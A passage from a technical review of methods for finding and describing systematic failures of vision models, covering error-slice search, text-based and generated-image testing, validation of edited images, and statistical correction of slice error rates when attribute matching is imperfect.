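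The second source is the data. A VLM captions regions of sample images, focusing on one attribute, such as what is blocking the view. A language model extracts the values that recur ("by person", "by car"), merges synonyms, and rewrites them as phrases. This can reveal patterns in a dataset that would be hard to guess from the task alone.

A VLM then scores how well each object in the data fits each description, using its raw values for "yes" and "no" as described earlier. The score depends only on the difference between the two values. It is 0.5 if they are equal and 0.98 if "yes" is higher by 4. When Zhang and colleagues asked the model for a number directly instead, matching quality on part of their benchmark fell from 0.47 to 0.23. With "not sure" as a third answer alongside "yes" and "no", it fell to 0.18.

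The matching takes little compute. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the fairly small VLM used for it, needs about ten seconds per 1,000 images on one graphics processor. On a set of planted failures it was nearly as precise as GPT-4o (0.69 against 0.71), which took five minutes. An embedding model took a tenth of a second, but its precision was only 0.51.

Scoring single objects instead of whole pictures can also improve precision. If a detector finds four faces in a photograph and misses a fifth behind a hat, the four successes can hide the failure in the picture's overall score. For the description "faces partially hidden by objects", precision among the top ten cases was 0.80 when scoring objects and 0.60 when scoring pictures.

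HiBug2 would now compare error rates with a threshold. Zhang and colleagues instead check whether errors become more common as objects fit the description better:

1. Keep the objects that score above 0.5.
2. Sort them by score and slide a window along the list, skipping windows with too few objects (fewer than five, for example).
3. In each window, fit a straight line that relates errors to scores.
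4. Take the steepest slope from all the windows, and keep the description if that slope exceeds 0.2.

A slope of 0.2 means the error rate rises by two percentage points for every 0.1 increase in score. If snow causes the misses, signs that clearly have snow on them should be missed more often than doubtful cases. A VLM that falsely detects snow should not produce this pattern.

However, the test can reject a real failure. If a detector misses half of all snow-covered signs, whether the VLM scored them 0.7 or 0.99, the error rate is high but does not rise with the score, so the true slope is zero.

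### The results on Apple's benchmark

To measure how well such searches work, Zhang and colleagues built GESD, a benchmark of about 12,000 public images of everyday scenes, streets and faces. They ran four object detectors and one segmentation model on the images and pooled the mistakes. Three experienced researchers then defined 42 error slices, such as "closed umbrella missed" and "dumpster mistaken for a truck", with half for detection and half for segmentation. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching cases to the slices.

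The main score is precision at 10. For each expert slice, it takes the group from the software that matches best, and gives the share of that group's top ten cases that belong to the slice. On the detection slices, the results were:

| | GH-ESD | HiBug2 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision at 10 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Number of descriptions | 102 | 3,666 |
| Share of descriptions that match an expert slice (precision) | 0.74 | 0.36 |
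| Share of expert slices that some description matches (recall) | 0.90 | 0.71 |

GH-ESD's lead in precision at 10 is modest. The score is an average over 21 slices, so going from complete failure to complete success on two of them would account for nearly all of the lead. When HiBug2 used the same language model as GH-ESD, the two scored almost the same on the top five cases (0.77 against 0.78). But the score could use the best match from thousands of groups for HiBug2 and from only about a hundred for GH-ESD, which still came out ahead. For someone who has to read the list, the shorter length probably matters more than the lead of a tenth of a point.

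Most of GH-ESD's performance came from descriptions based on general knowledge. Its precision at 10 was 0.62 with only these descriptions, practically the same as HiBug2's, and 0.21 with only the descriptions drawn from the data. The two sources overlapped by just 14%, and using both raised precision to 0.73, so the descriptions drawn from the data did help.

Older benchmarks distinguish the methods less well. On Waterbirds, where the planted failures are birds in front of the wrong background, GH-ESD and Domino both score perfectly. On the hardest version of NICO++, a collection with several such misleading contexts, GH-ESD scores 0.69, LADDER (another language-driven method) 0.54, and Domino 0.27.

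### How far the benchmark can be trusted

Unlike a real audit, GESD is designed so that every error has a known explanation. For every object outside the expert slices, Zhang and colleagues replaced the detector's output with the correct answer. This also erases any real weakness that the three experts overlooked, so a description of such a weakness counts as a false alarm. The replacement may have affected one of their examples, in which GH-ESD rejected "very distant cars" because the errors followed no consistent trend. Distant cars are not among the expert slices, so if the example came from GESD, many of the relevant errors would have been removed.

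The choice of slices also favours general knowledge. The experts worked from the pooled mistakes of several detectors, which probably highlighted common difficulties. A language model trained on a lot of text about computer vision is likely to name the same ones. For a camera in an unusual factory, descriptions drawn from the data might matter much more than one would expect from the figure of 0.21.

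A high precision at 10 doesn't guarantee a correct description either. In the segmentation half of the benchmark, one expert slice consists of airplanes that the model outlined badly because something blocked the view. GH-ESD's best match was "airplanes with custom paint jobs", with a precision of 0.9. In the detection half, "out of focus person" scored 0.9 for people whom the detectors had missed inside cars. Both descriptions retrieved mostly the right images but were wrong about why the models failed. An engineer who acted on the airplane description would collect pictures of painted airplanes. The overwriting may contribute to this problem. No other segmentation slice involves airplanes, so nearly any phrase that retrieves badly outlined airplanes will match the right slice.

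The figures of 0.74 and 0.90 do concern the wording, but a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided which descriptions matched. Its instructions were fairly strict, requiring the same objects, context and conditions. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro had also written GH-ESD's descriptions, and it may have matched its own phrasing more readily than HiBug2's strings of tags. GH-ESD's list is shorter regardless of the judge, but people who don't know which method wrote each description could better assess how much more accurate its entries are.

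The steepest of many slopes may also be steep only by chance. Suppose five objects score 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95, and the detector misses only the last. That single error produces a slope of 2, ten times the threshold. Larger windows reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. If a detector misses 10% of objects regardless of the condition, a window of 50 objects with scores spread evenly from 0.5 to 1 will exceed the threshold about a quarter of the time. Searching more windows for the steepest slope can only raise that chance.

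Zhang and colleagues partly answer this by repeating the check with Spearman's rank correlation, which measures from −1 to 1 how consistently one quantity rises with another. A description passed only if the correlation was at least 0.5 and its p-value, the probability of a correlation at least that strong arising by chance, was below 0.05. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, hardly changed, going from 0.77 to 0.78.

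It also stayed stable under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the accepted results. With 100 descriptions and a limit of 5%, the procedure finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.0005 × k, and accepts the k descriptions with the smallest p-values.

This makes it unlikely that chance slopes produced the benchmark result. It is weaker evidence about ordinary data, because the overwriting had removed most of the stray errors that could form a false trend. The procedure corrects for testing many descriptions, but it doesn't correct for trying many windows on each one unless the p-values already do. An auditor can avoid both problems by testing the accepted descriptions on fresh images, as Gao and colleagues did with Domino's captions.

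Zhang and colleagues did apply one description, "bicycle partially occluded by a person", to other images. They scored the COCO training images against it and gave the matches extra weight while training a detector further. The detector's average precision on bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6 out of 100, compared with 28.6 after ordinary further training on all the bicycle images. The weighted training also used a learning rate five times as high, so some of the gain may come from larger training steps.

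### Taking the words from the system itself

In all of these methods, the words come from outside the system under test. *CB-SLICE* instead takes them from the system itself, using concept bottleneck models. These classifiers first predict a set of named concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry" in a photograph of a skin lesion, and then choose a category from those predictions alone. A researcher can switch a concept on or off and see how the final answer changes. The method finds the concepts that most influence the wrong answers, groups the mistakes by their concept predictions, and describes each group with the concepts that contribute most to placing images in it.

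A description obtained this way refers to something the classifier uses. But the auditor needs a classifier with this design and training data with concept labels, and can find only failures that the chosen concepts can express. Domino needs only the system's outputs, so it also works on a commercial detector whose internals the auditor cannot see.

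## Testing a description when no recorded images match it

Tags and clusters are of little use for a condition that hardly occurs in the data, such as a snow-covered stop sign at dusk. An auditor who can't wait to collect real examples can instead test the vector of a sentence, an image generated from a prompt, or a real photograph with one feature edited. All three substitutes have exposed real weaknesses, but each can also suggest a weakness that doesn't exist or miss one that does, and missed weaknesses are harder to notice.

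### Putting a sentence in place of the image

*Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language* (Zhang et al., 2023) describes DrML, a method that needs no test images. It works on small classifiers trained on CLIP's image vectors. CLIP maps sentences into the same space as images, so an auditor can give such a classifier the vector for "a photo of a duck in a forest" and see which category it predicts.

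This works, which is surprising because CLIP's image and text vectors form two separate clusters. The modality gap, g = x − y, is the difference between an image's vector x and its caption's vector y. On COCO, where every vector has length 1, the average gap for a type of object has length about 0.88.

But the gap is nearly the same for every type of object (cosine similarity to the average gap is 0.94), and it lies at right angles to the directions in which images differ from one another. A linear classifier multiplies the vector by a set of weights w, and

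w·x = w·(y + g) = w·y + w·g

If w is at right angles to g, the last term is zero and the sentence gets the same score as the image. Zhang and colleagues prove that a linear classifier ends up with such weights if the gap has these properties and training uses squared error with a penalty on large weights.

For example, the earlier stop-sign space could have a third axis that records only whether a vector came from a picture or a text. The photograph of a covered sign would then be at (4, 3, 1) and its caption at (4, 3, −1). Weights of (1, −0.5, 0) give both a score of 2.5. Weights of (1, −0.5, 0.5) give the photograph 3 and the caption 2, so the caption would be a poor substitute for the photograph.

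The figure of 0.94 is for averages. For a single photograph and its caption it is 0.70, so one sentence is a rough substitute for a photograph, and DrML uses many differently worded sentences for each slice. The researchers tested it on classifiers with known weaknesses. One had learned to tell waterbirds from landbirds using photographs in which 95% of each kind appeared in its usual habitat. Another had learned to tell triangles from squares using only orange triangles and green squares.

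| Slice | Accuracy predicted from text (%) | Accuracy on images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 32.6 | 32.3 |
| Landbirds on water | 70.3 | 65.2 |
| Green triangles | 16.4 | 6.2 |
| Orange squares | 29.9 | 3.4 |
| Pink triangles | 50.4 | 98.6 |
| Red triangles | 56.5 | 99.5 |

The text test put the real weaknesses at the bottom of each list, but its accuracy figures for the shapes were far off. The researchers count pink triangles as a correctly identified weakness, since the classifier never saw pink in training. But this was a false alarm, because the classifier got nearly all of the pink triangles right.

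Across all slices, the correlation between predicted and actual performance was between 0.68 and 0.79 on three datasets. Testing on 20 generated images per slice gave correlations of only 0.53 to 0.59, though with an image generator from 2022. Sentences also helped repair the model, as further training on text alone raised accuracy on waterbirds on land from 32% to 56%.

DrML never runs the system's image encoder. If CLIP's image encoder confuses a snow-covered stop sign with a snowdrift, testing the sentence "stop sign covered by snow" won't reveal the error. DrML also can't test a commercial detector that accepts only images, so for most systems the auditor has to produce images.

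### Generating images from a prompt

In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) start from an operational design domain written as a list of dimensions. For minivans, they used viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, which give 18,720 combinations. Their method, PromptAttack, writes each combination into a prompt, generates 16 images with Stable Diffusion, and takes the classifier's median confidence so that a few bad images don't skew the result.

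Testing every combination would take almost 300,000 images. The researchers instead chose 1,230 combinations that include every possible trio of values from different dimensions at least once. "Rear view, orange, snow" is therefore sure to appear, but perhaps with only one size and one background. The test could miss a failure that depends on four or five conditions at once.

The search found the prompt "rear view of small orange minivan in front of snowy forest". The classifier ViT-B/16 labelled 300 of 1,000 such pictures as snowplows. Snow, orange colour or a rear view alone did not cause the error, so testing each separately would have missed it. The researchers suggest that snowplows are more often orange and more often in snowy forests than minivans are, and that a rear view hides the fact that the minivan has no plow.

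Other classifiers made this mistake at different rates on pictures from the same prompt. The older VGG16 labelled 25% of them as snowplows, and the newer ConvNeXt-B only 1%. Metzen and colleagues reasonably take ConvNeXt's success as a sign that the pictures do show minivans. But they also found 16 matching photographs in LAION-5B, and ConvNeXt labelled 6 of those as snowplows and VGG16 labelled 8. Six out of 16 gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15% to 65%. The generated pictures therefore greatly understated how often ConvNeXt makes this mistake on real ones.

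The amount of snow in a scene can vary, but a prompt either mentions snow or doesn't. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) control the amount with a number, s. They train a small set of adjustments, θ_snow, to the image generator's parameters θ, and generate images with θ + s·θ_snow. Raising s takes the same scene from a dusting to heavy snow. The classifier's failure point is the smallest s at which it gets the image wrong.

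The tests covered more than 40 classifiers and 14 conditions. Failures increased gradually as snow increased, but many appeared abruptly as images became more cartoon-like, perhaps because "comic book" is an ImageNet category. The ranking of classifiers sometimes changed with the strength of the condition, so testing at a single strength could favour the wrong classifier. The sliders are laborious to make because each of the 100 object categories needs a separate slider for each condition. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) presents *HyNEA*, a method that instead adapts the generator to each test case and avoids large-scale retraining.

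### Editing one feature of a real photograph

Photographs of snowy signs differ from other photographs in more than snow. The light is flatter and the roads are emptier, and either could cause the detector's mistakes. If an editor adds snow to a photograph and changes nothing else, a new mistake is much better evidence that snow is the cause.

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) generates test images automatically by editing photographs. One model captions a photograph, a language model changes one aspect of the caption (such as the background or an adjective), and Stable Diffusion edits the photograph to match. A filter rejects edits where the change in the picture's CLIP vector points in a different direction from the change in the caption's. In one test, a classifier recognised a dog sled pulled by huskies but not the edited version with schnauzers.

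The test used 15 ImageNet categories in which classifiers are known to rely on context. As a control, the researchers also ran photographs through the image generator without editing them. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Classifier | Original | Regenerated without an edit | One random word changed | LANCE edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9 | 79.9 | 78.8 | 74.0 |
| ViT-B | 85.4 | 85.4 | 81.9 | 79.0 |
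| ConvNeXt | 85.4 | 85.2 | 85.8 | 81.2 |

The control pictures were regenerated without any edits, so they show that regeneration alone does no harm but don't rule out harm from editing.

The average drops in accuracy are also weaker evidence than they seem. Fifteen people checked 50 edited pictures and judged that the original label still fitted 95% of them. If a classifier gave the other 5% their original label before the edit and correctly changed it afterwards, bad edits alone would lower its measured accuracy by five points, which is most of the drop. The individual cases are more useful because an auditor can check that the edited picture of a dog sled still shows a dog sled.

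### SAIA: an agent that tests its own explanations

PromptAttack needs a list of conditions, and LANCE needs a list of edit types. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) presents SAIA, an agent that instead chooses each experiment based on the previous results. The agent is a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that writes short programs, which can run the system under test, retrieve the photographs that score highest, and generate or edit images. Its goal is to name a feature, other than the object itself, that affects how strongly the system responds to the object.

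Once the agent has an explanation, another copy of the language model writes ten prompts for images that should score high if the explanation is right, and ten for images that should score low. An image generator produces the images and the system scores them. If the two groups' average scores are too close, the agent gets the results and starts another round, up to a maximum of ten. Most runs stop after two to four rounds, and ten rounds cost about $3.

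In one run, the agent first concluded that a suit detector relied on corporate settings. Some corporate pictures then scored low and others scored high. After more experiments, the agent concluded that the detector relied on a man wearing the suit.

To measure how well this works, Li and colleagues built 130 recognition models, each designed to rely on a planted feature. The 18 kinds of feature include colours, materials, backgrounds, and the age or gender of a person in the picture. Each model combines an ordinary object detector with a second model that checks for the planted feature. If the feature is absent, the combined model multiplies the detector's score by 1 − α, so a score of 0.8 falls to 0.08 when α = 0.9 and to 0.4 when α = 0.5.

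The main measure is the share of 20 new generated images for which an explanation correctly predicts a high or low score. SAIA's results rose over the rounds and approached those of the correct description. SAIA beat both a similar agent without the self-check and the best of ten separate runs of that agent, so extra attempts alone do not explain the gain. However, the measure is nearly the same test that SAIA uses to revise its explanations.

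In a more independent comparison, GPT-4 judged which of two explanations was closer to the correct description. With strong reliances (α = 0.9), it chose SAIA's explanation in 59% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the competitor. This is a fairly small advantage, since 50% would mean no difference.

The self-check mattered more when a model relied on two features. Five models responded fully only if both features were present, such as a bench being wooden and being on a beach. SAIA named both features for four of these models, while the agent without the self-check named both for none. For another five models, either feature was enough, and SAIA named both for only one of them. It found neither feature for three of the five, so the researchers' suggestion that it stopped after finding one does not explain those failures. A likelier reason is that changing one feature at a time reveals little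 when either is enough. If the auditor moves a wooden bench off the beach, the score stays high because the bench is still wooden.

SAIA also found that YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. A poster by Li and colleagues gives the agent's fuller wording, "side-view walking poses in urban crossing contexts", which covers pose as well as location. The detector's average score was 0.54 on generated pictures that fitted the explanation and 0.33 on those that didn't. On real photographs the scores were 0.49 and 0.07.

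The real photographs strongly support the claim that the detector does worse on pedestrians away from crossings, but they are weaker evidence that the missing crossing is the cause, because pedestrians elsewhere may also be further away or partly hidden. Editing the stripes out of the crossing photographs without changing the people would help separate these explanations.

### Errors caused by generated images

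An edited image may lack the requested feature. *ImagenWorld* (2026), an evaluation of recent image generators, reports that editors sometimes return the picture unchanged or produce a new one. If an editor fails to add snow to a picture of a sign, the detector finds the sign and the auditor records a pass without having tested the detector on snow.

Sometimes the object disappears from the generated image instead. In *DILLEMA* (2025), human checkers found that only 1 of 300 test images had lost its original label. In a smaller check of driving scenes, pedestrians were still present in only 11 of the 13 cases on which the checkers agreed. If the pedestrian has disappeared, a detector that correctly reports an empty road would be marked wrong.

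An image generator can change other features along with the requested one. When LANCE changed "woman" to "lifeguard", the generator also altered the person's apparent gender and made them muscular. One generator that SAIA used drew a man almost every time the prompt was "a person wearing a tie". A tie detector's reliance on men is hard to discover if every test picture contains a man, and SAIA needed more rounds when the generator had this bias.

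The system may also make mistakes because of how generated pictures look. In a test by Dünkel and colleagues, ResNet-50 classified 68% of plain Stable Diffusion images correctly, and 74% after they tuned the generator to resemble ImageNet more closely. Neither set contained snow or fog. An auditor should therefore compare generated images of snowy signs with generated images of clean signs. If the clean signs were real photos, errors caused by the generator's flaws would be mistaken for an effect of snow.

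Generated pictures can be too easy as well. Dünkel and colleagues trained a classifier on real photographs and found that it did better on generated rain, snow and fog than on real photographs of such weather. They attribute this to other problems in the real photographs, such as poor image quality. That may be right, but photographs from a car's camera have those problems too. ConvNeXt's weakness on snowplows and YOLOv8's weakness on pedestrians also looked milder in generated pictures than in real ones.

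### Checking the pictures and the result

A second model can inspect each edit. In *SafetyPairs* (2025), a language model writes about five yes-or-no questions on what should have changed and what should have stayed the same, and another model answers them from the edited picture. For the stop sign, these might be "Is there snow on the sign?" and "Is there still one sign?" Any wrong answer disqualifies the picture. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) uses a VLM to pick the best of four edits of a robot's camera image, or to discard all four.

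*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) checks where the image changed. Software outlines the object named in the instruction, and an edit passes only if it changes enough inside the outline and little outside it. This would catch an editor that repainted the whole street, but it doesn't suit edits that should affect the whole picture, such as changing the scene to dusk.

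A model that inspects images can introduce its own bias. Dünkel and colleagues found that a CLIP filter removed 90% of the pictures that no longer showed the right object, but also 36% of the good ones. It tended to discard hard pictures, so the classifier's accuracy appeared to drop less than it did on pictures sorted by people. They then added comparisons with the original image, partly using a model trained without text, and the new filter removed 88% of the bad pictures and only 12% of the good ones. Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, limit manual work through active learning, in which software selects the images for a person to label.

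Controls help separate the effect of the condition from the effect of editing. The simplest control is to regenerate the picture without changing it, and a closer match is to make an irrelevant edit. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes edits that recolour one small object and preserve its shape and surroundings. Suppose a detector finds the sign in 95 of 100 original photographs, in 93 after regeneration, in 88 after an editor repaints a parked car, and in 60 after the editor adds snow. The 28-point drop from the repainted-car pictures is a better estimate of the snow's effect than the 35-point drop from the originals, which includes the effect of editing.

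Real photographs are still the best check, and a few can be enough. Collecting 16 for one suspicious prompt is feasible, but collecting them for all 1,230 would defeat the purpose of generating images. However, an auditor who looks for real photographs only after a failure will never recheck the conditions that a system passed. That auditor would not have rechecked ConvNeXt on minivans, because its error rate on the generated images was only 1%. The auditor should therefore also find photographs for a few conditions that the system seemed to handle well, starting with those where a failure would be most dangerous.

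## Estimating the error rate when the matching is imperfect

Finding real photographs that fit a description usually requires a matcher, and every matcher makes mistakes. Gannamaneni and colleagues derived a formula that recovers a slice's true error rate from the observed one, provided someone has measured the matcher's reliability. The simple version works if the matcher's mistakes are unrelated to those of the system under test. If both fail on the same blurred or badly lit cases, the formula can give a low estimate for a slice whose true error rate is high.

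### Recovering the true error

Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 pedestrians, and 500 of them fit the description "pedestrian pushing a bicycle". The detector misses 40% of these and 10% of the rest. The matcher selects 750 pedestrians, but only 300 of them fit the description.

| | Fit (missed) | Don't fit (missed) | Observed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 300 (120) | 450 (45) | 165 of 750, or 22% |
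| Not selected | 200 (80) | 9,050 (905) | 985 of 9,250, or 10.6% |

The auditor sees only the last column. The detector's overall error is 11.5%, so the performance gap looks like 10.5 points when it is really 28.5.

The formula uses these symbols:

- e means that the detector gets a case wrong.
- S means that the case truly fits the description, and ¬S that it doesn't.
- C means that the matcher selected the case, and ¬C that it didn't.
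- p(e|S) is the error rate on the true slice, which the auditor wants to know. p(e|C) and p(e|¬C) are the two observed error rates.
- p_C is the matcher's precision, here 300/750 = 0.4.
- p_¬C is the share of unselected cases that really don't fit, here 9,050/9,250 = 0.978.
- r_C is the matcher's recall, here 300/500 = 0.6.

In the independent case, the detector misses fitting pedestrians equally often whether or not the matcher selected them, and the same holds for the others. Each observed rate is then a weighted average of the same two unknown rates:

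p(e|C) = p_C · p(e|S) + (1 − p_C) · p(e|¬S)

p(e|¬C) = (1 − p_¬C) · p(e|S) + p_¬C · p(e|¬S)

Solving the two equations for p(e|S) gives

p(e|S) = [p(e|C) · p_¬C − p(e|¬C) · (1 − p_C)] / (p_C + p_¬C − 1)

With the numbers above, this is (0.22 × 0.978 − 0.1065 × 0.6) / 0.378, or 40%.

The denominator is the share of fitting cases among the selected pedestrians (40%) minus their share among the unselected (2.2%). Imperfect matching multiplies the difference in error between the two groups by this amount, reducing it from 30 points to 11.4. If the matcher selected pedestrians at random, the denominator would be zero, and no formula could recover the slice's error from its selections. Gannamaneni and colleagues therefore discard results when the denominator is close to zero.

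A small denominator also magnifies uncertainty. The researchers estimate precision by having people check 60 cases per attribute. If 24 of the 60 fit, the 95% confidence interval for precision is roughly 28% to 52%. The corrected error rate would be 54% at the lower end of that interval and 33% at the upper end.

Recall is even harder to estimate for a rare condition. If one of 60 unselected pedestrians fits, the matcher has missed about 154 in total and its recall is 66%. If three fit, it has missed about 463 and its recall is 39%. Estimating the error rate in the independent case doesn't require recall.

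### When the matcher and the detector fail on the same cases

Now suppose that some of the pedestrians are blurred, which makes them hard for both the matcher and the detector. The detector misses 20% of the 300 fitting pedestrians that the matcher selected and 70% of the 200 that it did not select. It still misses 200 of the 500 in total, so the true error is still 40%. But the observed error falls to 14%, and the formula raises it to only 18%.

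The full formula adds two terms to the independent case. With D for the denominator, they are

δ_S · (p_C · p_¬C / D − r_C) + δ_¬S · (p_C − 1) · p_¬C / D

Here δ_S is the detector's error on fitting cases that the matcher overlooked, minus its error on those the matcher selected. In the example, δ_S is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 and its multiplier is 0.434, so the first term adds the missing 22 points.

In the second term, δ_¬S is the detector's error on wrong matches minus its error on the cases that the matcher rightly left out. Suppose the detector misses 10% of pedestrians whether or not they are pushing a bicycle, except that it misses 20% of the 450 wrong matches because they are blurred. The simple formula then gives an error of 26% for pedestrians pushing a bicycle, although the true figure is 10%. Shared failures can therefore make the formula show a weakness that doesn't exist, as well as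 hide a real one.

To calculate δ_S and δ_¬S, an auditor has to know which cases the matcher got wrong, and finding them takes a lot of labelling by hand. Gannamaneni and colleagues leave both terms out when they apply the formula.

Researchers who check lenders and insurers for discrimination have the same problem when they must infer people's race from addresses or names. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) shows that such guesses can overstate or understate the difference between groups, depending on how the guesses relate to the decisions. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026), the errors in the guesses varied with neighbourhoods' racial composition and economic conditions, and remained correlated with the part of the price that other factors did not explain. *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (2022)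 advises trusting an uncorrected estimate only if the guesses are accurate and the true difference is small, which is a difficult condition for an auditor who is looking for large differences.

When the matcher and the system under test are both vision models, their mistakes are probably related. Blur removes fine detail that many such models depend on. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that CLIP's vectors for different kinds of object also move closer together as image quality falls, which makes those objects harder to tell apart. *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (2026) found that CLIP-based descriptions of darkened, blurred or partly covered street scenes often left out pedestrians and traffic signs.

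*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that different models' errors on the same data were positively correlated, and that similar designs tended to produce similar errors. An auditor should therefore avoid a matcher built on the same image network as the system under test. Gannamaneni and colleagues also report that independence did not always hold in their experiments.

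### The search on synthetic and real data

Gannamaneni and colleagues start with attributes from an operational design domain, such as a pedestrian's age, clothing colour and whether something blocks the view. CLIP labels each case with a value for every attribute, unless the dataset already records it. A program called SliceLine then checks every single value and every pair of values from different attributes. It scores each slice as

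0.95 × (slice error − overall error) / overall error − 0.05 × (cases outside the slice / cases inside it)

The second part penalises small slices. In the first example, the bicycle slice scores 0.25 with the observed error and 1.40 with the corrected error and size. The researchers search once with observed errors and once with corrected errors, then merge the two lists.

The first test of the method used an artificial table with 200,000 rows and nine two-valued attributes. These give 18 single values and 144 pairs, of which about 30 were truly weak. With accurate labels, the search found essentially the same slices with or without the correction. When precision was between 10% and 40%, the uncorrected search found only a few weak slices, while the merged search found most of them but also produced more false alarms. The labelling mistakes were added at random, so the test could not show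 what happens when the matcher and the system fail on the same cases.

The second test used about 200,000 celebrity photographs that already had attribute labels, so the researchers could calculate the true errors. The classifier recognised a person in 94.4% of the photographs but tended to classify people in hats as an "artifact". For women in hats, the observed error was 38%, the corrected error 61% and the true error 69%.

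The correction did less well on some other slices. For people in hats without beards, the observed error was 33% and the true error 51%, but the corrected error was 69%, as far above the true error as the observed error was below it. Across the seven slices the researchers list, the correction reduced the average gap between the estimated and true error from 16 points to 10, and six of the seven corrected figures were too high. Gannamaneni and colleagues argue that overestimating an error is safer than underestimating it. That is reasonable for a first warning, but an overestimate could still lead a company with limited money for new data to spend it on the wrong condition.

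The correction did improve the ranking. The merged search's top seven slices included the six that were truly worst. The uncorrected search had ranked pale-skinned people in hats first. The corrected search discarded that slice because CLIP was so poor at recognising pale skin that the denominator was close to zero.

Domino did worse on the same photographs. Its top group contained 64% of all the classifier's misses, with descriptions such as "a photo of the vocalist person". But the comparison favours the new method, because the researchers defined the reference slices with the same attributes that the method searches.

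The third test covered pedestrians in street and railway scenes, where the true errors were unknown. The researchers cropped each pedestrian and removed the smallest crops, in which people also struggle to judge attributes. On the remaining crops, CLIP's precision was at least 84% for gender, but for "young" it ranged from 42% to 69% across the three datasets. In one set of street scenes, CLIP found only 23% of the people in bright clothing.

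Some of the results are hard to believe. All five of the weakest slices for one street detector included the label "not blurry", and the corrected figures imply that the detector misses 12.6% of pedestrians who are not blurry but only 5.7% of pedestrians overall. CLIP was right about "not blurry" 48% of the time and about "blurry" 71% of the time, which gives the correction formula a denominator of 0.19. The formula therefore multiplied a small difference between two poorly separated groups by more than five. This is a likelier explanation than the detector being better at finding blurry pedestrians.

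The researchers report a corrected error of 100% for young, dark-skinned people in railway scenes. However, they also report a gap of 46 points from the overall error of 64%, which implies that the formula gave 110%. When the search combines two attributes, the formula multiplies their denominators. The product here is about 0.18, so even modest mistakes in the inputs can produce impossible values.

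A segmentation model tested on the other street scenes failed on 1.5% of pedestrians overall and on an estimated 5.9% of those with dark skin. This may be a real and serious weakness, but CLIP's precision for dark skin was only 55% on these pictures. If CLIP tends to apply that label to people in shadow, and shadow also makes them harder to outline, the estimate is too high. Someone needs to label a sample by hand before anyone can accept or dismiss the finding.

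### How reliable current matchers are

Newer vision-language models are more accurate than CLIP on many tasks, but their accuracy still varies greatly with the condition they are labeling. *AnchorReasoning* (2026) compared labels from Qwen3-VL-8B with people's labels on 7,450 driving images. The two sets of labels agreed on the time of day in every image, on visibility in 89%, on the weather in 84% and on the type of driving scenario in 77%. In a separate set of 3,720 vehicles, they agreed on the vehicle type for 99%.

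Those averages can hide very poor matching in the conditions an auditor cares about. Yoo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm*, tested the same model on weather in northern Europe, with 100 images for each combination:

| Weather | Correct by day (%) | Correct at night (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 89 | 90 |
| Dense fog | 96 | 65 |
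| Light fog | 56 | 9 |
| Clear | 75 | 21 |

Two other models recognised light fog at night in only 4% and 5% of the images. Half of the foggy images in this set were taken at night, but if an auditor used Qwen3-VL-8B to collect the foggy images, 67% of the correct matches would be daytime scenes. If a detector makes more errors in fog at night than during the day, the auditor would underestimate its error rate in fog.

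Precision also depends on how common the condition is. The model labelled 53 of the 200 clear images as snowy, often because it detected snow on the road. In a collection with few snowy scenes, mistakes like this could easily outnumber the correct matches. An auditor therefore can't measure precision on one dataset and assume it holds for another.

Tests of simple visual questions also suggest that perception is a weak spot. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy problems, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and related questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text. The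 test uses questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so these figures don't measure a matcher's everyday error rate. They are still relevant because matching is mostly perception.

*HumanSightBench* (2026) likewise found consistent weaknesses on 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), perception errors caused 53% of 8,573 failures on intuitive visual reasoning tasks. On tasks that at least five models failed, a median of 80% of those models failed for the same reason.

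Asking a model again is unlikely to fix such mistakes. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) ran six models three times on a task where they had to list the colours along paths in images, in order. When two runs of a model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time, depending on the model.

A vote among several models helps less than their number suggests. *Hidden Clones* (2026) calculated that 17 vision-language models with strongly correlated errors were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) gives examples in which three separately trained models confidently chose the same wrong answer. Both studies compare vision-language models with one another, not with detectors, so they support the worry about shared failures only indirectly.

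### Checking a random sample by hand

An auditor who can't assume independence can have people label a random sample that includes cases the matcher rejected. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a way to combine such a sample with a model's labels for a much larger set, called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form,

estimate = average model label on the large set + average of (human label − model label) on the sample

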